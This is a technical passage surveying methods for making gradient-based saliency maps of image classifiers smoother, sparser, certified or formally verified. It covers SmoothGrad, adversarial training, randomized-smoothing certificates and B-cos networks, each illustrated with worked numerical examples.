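smoothed map = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), summed over n copies

M can be any gradient-based map, and each copy gets fresh random noise. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Noise of 10% is about 25 brightness steps, so the result describes a range of visibly grainy pictures around the original.

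They argued for averaging after following the gradient at one pixel along a short line between two pictures that look the same to a person. The network classified every picture on the line correctly, but the gradient swung sharply. They suspected these swings were meaningless but admitted that nobody could tell in advance whether the speckle in a map reflects how the network works. They also judged the smoothed maps only by eye. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still called the meaning of the speckle uncertain. Some of it probably does reflect how the network works, since Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary networks rely on patterns that look like noise to people.

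Dombrowski and colleagues get a similar effect by replacing every ReLU with softplus when computing the map, while keeping the ReLUs for predictions. In the network that outputs the larger of two inputs, the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) with ReLU, but only from about (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525) with softplus at β = 10.

For a network with a single ReLU, they proved that this replacement is the same as averaging over infinitely many noisy copies, with a bell-shaped noise that gets narrower as β grows. In the larger-of-two network, β = 10 corresponds to noise of a little over 0.1 in each input. There is no such proof for deep networks, but softplus and SmoothGrad maps look alike. Softplus needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

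Lowering β also recovered the original maps for photographs that Dombrowski and colleagues had manipulated. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead, but the researchers found both kinds of smoothed map much harder to manipulate than the plain gradient.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out that smoothing doesn't repair faults in the method it smooths. Suppose one network computes 2x and receives x = 3, so it outputs 6. Another computes 2x − 2 and receives the same inputs shifted up by 1, so it gets 4 and also outputs 6. Gradient times input gives scores of 6 and 8, although the networks do the same thing, and averaging over noise doesn't change either score.

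### Does a smoothed map still describe the network?

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, treat a smoothed map as the plain gradient of a different, smoother network f̃. They define the explanation gap as the total, over the data, of

‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖²

For the larger-of-two network at (1.00, 0.99), the gradients are (1, 0) and (0.525, 0.475). They differ by 0.475 in each component, so this point contributes 0.475² + 0.475², or about 0.45.

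Usually f̃ can't be written down, so they measure how grainy each map is and use the difference as a proxy for the gap. On a small image classifier with ReLUs, the plain gradient scored 0.390 and SmoothGrad 0.286, a gap of 0.104. They then trained the same design with softplus in place of ReLU from the start. Its plain gradient scored 0.202, and the gap was zero because they applied no smoothing after training.

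The stand-in is a weak measure of faithfulness, because two maps can be equally grainy and highlight different objects. Integrated gradients had a gap of only 0.007 on the ReLU network, even though it measures something different from the gradient. The experiment does show that SmoothGrad removes a good deal of detail, and that there is less detail to remove when a network has been trained to be smooth.

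### Training against attacks

Adversarial training changes the network itself. It looks for weights θ that

minimise the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

where L is the loss and y is the correct answer for x. For each batch of pictures, a computer first searches for the most damaging perturbations, usually by repeating small steps of Goodfellow and colleagues' fast attack. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed pictures. With 20 to 40 attack steps per batch, training takes roughly 20 to 40 times as much computation as usual.

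Adversarial training was meant to help networks resist attacks, but it also changed their saliency maps. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) trace this observation to 2019 work by Tsipras and colleagues, who noticed that the gradients of these networks line up with features that people consider relevant. Around the same time, Engstrom and colleagues found that feature visualisations of these networks look recognisable without the usual restrictions on the search.

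The gradients also become sparser, meaning that most of their entries are close to zero. If ε is small, the loss is almost linear around each picture, and the worst perturbation raises it by about

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

where g is the gradient of the loss. Adversarial training therefore acts much like ordinary training with a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

Penalties of this kind set small gradient entries to zero. Suppose that, without the penalty, the training loss is lowest when an entry equals c and rises by ½(g − c)² when it equals g instead. Adding a penalty of 0.1|g| moves an entry of 0.8 to 0.7 and an entry of 0.05 to exactly zero. A penalty on the square, ½ × 0.1g², would only shrink the small entry to about 0.045.

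This explains why the maps have fewer bright pixels, but not why those pixels trace objects. Ilyas and colleagues argue that fragile patterns are useless to a network under attack, so it has to rely on patterns that a small perturbation can't reverse. These tend to be shapes and outlines that people can see.

Lunk and colleagues gave a stricter version of the penalty argument in October 2026. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, two possible answers, and a variant of adversarial training combined with weight decay. Let the numbers of training examples and hidden units grow, while ε and the strength of the weight decay shrink at matching rates. The trained networks then approach a classifier with the lowest achievable error, as measured by the loss. (Strictly, the theorem says this of some subsequence of them.) If several classifiers are equally good, training picks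 one that minimises

average of (|∂f/∂x₁| + … + |∂f/∂xₙ|) + α × complexity

Complexity here measures how large the network's weights have to be, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to ε.

The theorem doesn't cover deep networks or the original form of adversarial training with the usual loss. It also shows only that training penalises the gradient's sum, not that the resulting map is sparse. A low sum alone doesn't make a map sparse, because a gradient with ten entries of 0.1 has the same sum as one with a single entry of 1.

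In their experiments with ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, stronger adversarial training came with smaller gradients and more entries near zero. A measure that ignores the gradient's overall size showed the same trend, so the extra near-zero entries weren't simply a result of every entry shrinking. Neither weight decay nor training against perturbations of limited length raised that measure. The latter result fits the theory, because the matching penalty for those perturbations is the gradient's length, which doesn't favour zeros.

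### Sparser but sometimes less stable

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026) compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing step inside the network, and found a drawback. The results below are for plain gradient maps. The paper measures sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels score the same and close to 1 if one pixel has the whole score.

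| Pictures | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
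| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Instability is the largest value, over nearby pictures with the same answer, of

relative change in the map / change in the class scores

The increase in instability may come more from this ratio than from the maps. Adversarial training makes the class scores change less, which shrinks the denominator. If a map changes by 0.4 while the scores change by 0.2, the ratio is 2. If a robust network's map changes by 0.2 while its scores change by 0.05, the ratio is 4, although the map changed half as much. Relative changes are also large wherever a value in a map starts near zero, as most values in a sparse map do. When the same study added random noise to the pictures and compared the maps directly, adversarial training made the maps steadier on all three collections.

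The smoothing step takes the activations near the start of the network, averages each with its neighbours, mixes the filters using learned weights, and adds the result back to the original activations. By this measure, it recovered about two-thirds of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST but almost none on CIFAR-10.

Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision then rated maps from all three kinds of network on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average ratings for whether a map made them trust the classification were 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. In a direct comparison, 58% found the smoothed maps the easiest to understand. These ratings measure plausibility, since the students didn't have to predict what a network would do. They are also a little worrying, because the networks whose maps were trusted more were about ten percentage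 points less accurate on the same two collections.

The 25-point loss of accuracy on ImageNette came from training against changes of just one brightness step. Training for robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. Lunk and colleagues found that weak adversarial training kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training and still made the gradients noticeably sparser.

### Certified maps

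A map that has survived every attack so far might still fail against a better one. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore look for a guarantee. They divide the pixels of a map into the top K% and the rest, and repeat this for many noisy copies of the picture. If a pixel falls in the same group with a probability above τ, it provably stays in that group of the smoothed map for every perturbation shorter than

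R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

Here σ is the size of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.67, or 0.10. Pixels that switch groups too often get no certificate. The probabilities are estimates from 100 noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

The method works with any attribution map. Anani and colleagues tested 12 of them on 100 pictures and five ImageNet classifiers, including a 152-layer ResNet and a vision transformer. At the pixel level, the method could certify almost nothing in maps from the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. It could certify much more in maps from relevance propagation and RISE, which covers random parts of the picture and records how the output changes. RISE used 6,000 random masks for each map, so certifying one picture's map with 100 noisy copies takes 600,000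 runs of the network.

A radius of 0.10 is also very small. It covers changes of one brightness step to at most 650 of a picture's 150,528 values. Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks changed values by up to eight steps, which can move a picture more than 100 times the certified radius.

A certificate doesn't make a map informative either. When Anani and colleagues computed gradient maps at the last layer of one network, the maps received many certificates but showed nearly the same grid for every picture.

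### Explanations with a proof

Other researchers certify the network's answer instead of the map. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from formal logic, in which an explanation is a set of pixels that is enough to guarantee the answer. If these pixels keep their values, changing the others by up to ε cannot alter the answer. The explanation is minimal if removing any one pixel from the set would break this guarantee.

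Suppose a classifier gives its three inputs weights of 2, 1 and 1, its score is 0.25 above the threshold, and each input can change by up to 0.1. If the first input stays fixed, the other two can lower the score by at most 0.2, so the first input alone is an explanation. If the second and third stay fixed, the first can also lower the score by at most 0.2, so those two are another explanation. Both explanations are correct and minimal, but they have no input in common.

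To prove such a statement for a network, a program called a verifier works out the range of values each unit can take. The unit with weights of 2 and −3, inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 and a constant of 0.1 has a sum of 0.5. If each input can move by 0.05, the sum stays between 0.25 and 0.75, so the ReLU stays on. In later layers the ranges become too wide to show whether a ReLU is on or off, and the verifier has to treat the two as separate cases. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases.

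Testing pixels one at a time is slow, but a program can't simply free every pixel that is harmless alone. In the example, the first and second inputs are each harmless alone, but together they can lower the score by 0.3 and flip the answer. Boumazouza and colleagues bound the combined effect of many pixels and free them together. This gave the first explanations of their kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The bounds are cautious, so the explanations may include pixels that aren't needed.

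The largest network tested in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) has 17.2 million parameters and 230,000 ReLUs. That is less than a third of the parameters of AlexNet, from 2012. Earlier researchers had trained the network to make its robustness easier to verify. Even so, a standard explanation took an average of more than seven hours per CIFAR-10 picture, measured on three pictures. It also did not distinguish pixels that matter from pixels on which the verifier ran out of time.

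De Palma and colleagues separate these two groups, which cut the time to about 1.8 hours. On handwritten digits, their explanations for the same network design covered 457 of 784 pixels on average. The verifier had found a change that flips the answer for 207 of these, and 249 were undecided. An explanation that includes more than half the picture is hard to use. In one example, though, the decisive pixels covered a small part of the picture and pointed to a recognisable change from one digit to another.

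Faster computers will be of limited help. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) noted in November that verifiers still don't scale to state-of-the-art networks. Finding the smallest explanation for a general deep network is also at least as hard as every problem in a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is larger.

### Networks built to be read

Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers are one attempt to make a network readable by design. B-cos networks do something similar for attribution maps. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) gives the formula for a unit with weights w and input x:

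output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (ŵ · x)

where ŵ is w scaled to a length of one, and cos(x, w) is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2 and an input of length 5, a perfectly aligned unit outputs 5. If the cosine is 0.1, the output is 0.05 instead of the 0.5 that a weighted sum would give. A unit can respond strongly only if its weights resemble the input, so training pushes the weights to look like what they detect.

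There are no added constants, and the formula multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. A whole stack of such layers therefore reduces to

f(x) = W(x) x

Multiplying each pixel by its entry in W(x) gives scores that add up exactly to the output. *FaCT* (2025) combines this with sparse autoencoders to give such scores to concepts as well as pixels.

ReLU networks allow a similar rewriting, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out that the resulting weights don't generally resemble the input. Exactness alone also doesn't make a map steady. The larger-of-two network has an exact summary of this kind for every input, but its map still jumps.

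The B-cos design has been applied to larger models than verified explanations have. *B-cosification* (2024) converts existing networks by changing their units and training them further. It converted a version of CLIP with a 50-layer image network, using either ImageNet or captioned pictures. The 2025 work on diffusion models extends the design to image generators.

### Explaining one network with another

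An explanation of an adversarially trained network doesn't explain the ordinary network that people use. The same goes for a B-cos version of CLIP and, to a lesser degree, for a map computed with softplus in place of ReLU.

The objection is right if someone keeps the ordinary network for decisions and uses the robust one only to explain them. The robust network is then a surrogate model, and its fidelity can be poor. On ImageNette, the ordinary network is 96.3% accurate and the robust one 70.8%, so they disagree on at least 25.5% of the pictures. Even where they agree, the ordinary network may have used a faint texture while the robust one used the animal's ears. The robust network's cleaner map would then leave out the texture that makes the ordinary network easy to fool.

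*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) argues that the weights of standard networks already align meaningfully with their inputs, and that a softened backward pass can reveal this alignment without retraining. But the method raises the same doubt as SmoothGrad, because the result is no longer the network's own gradient.

The objection no longer applies if the robust network replaces the ordinary one, because its maps then describe the network actually in use. This is close to Rudin's advice, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy is lost. On ImageNette, the robust network would make about eight times as many errors. Lunk and colleagues' results suggest that the loss can be small with weak adversarial training, although such a network resists only weak attacks.

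Replacing an ordinary network doesn't help explain decisions it has already made. A hospital that has to account for last year's diagnoses needs to study the network it used then, for example by altering the scans and running that network on them again.
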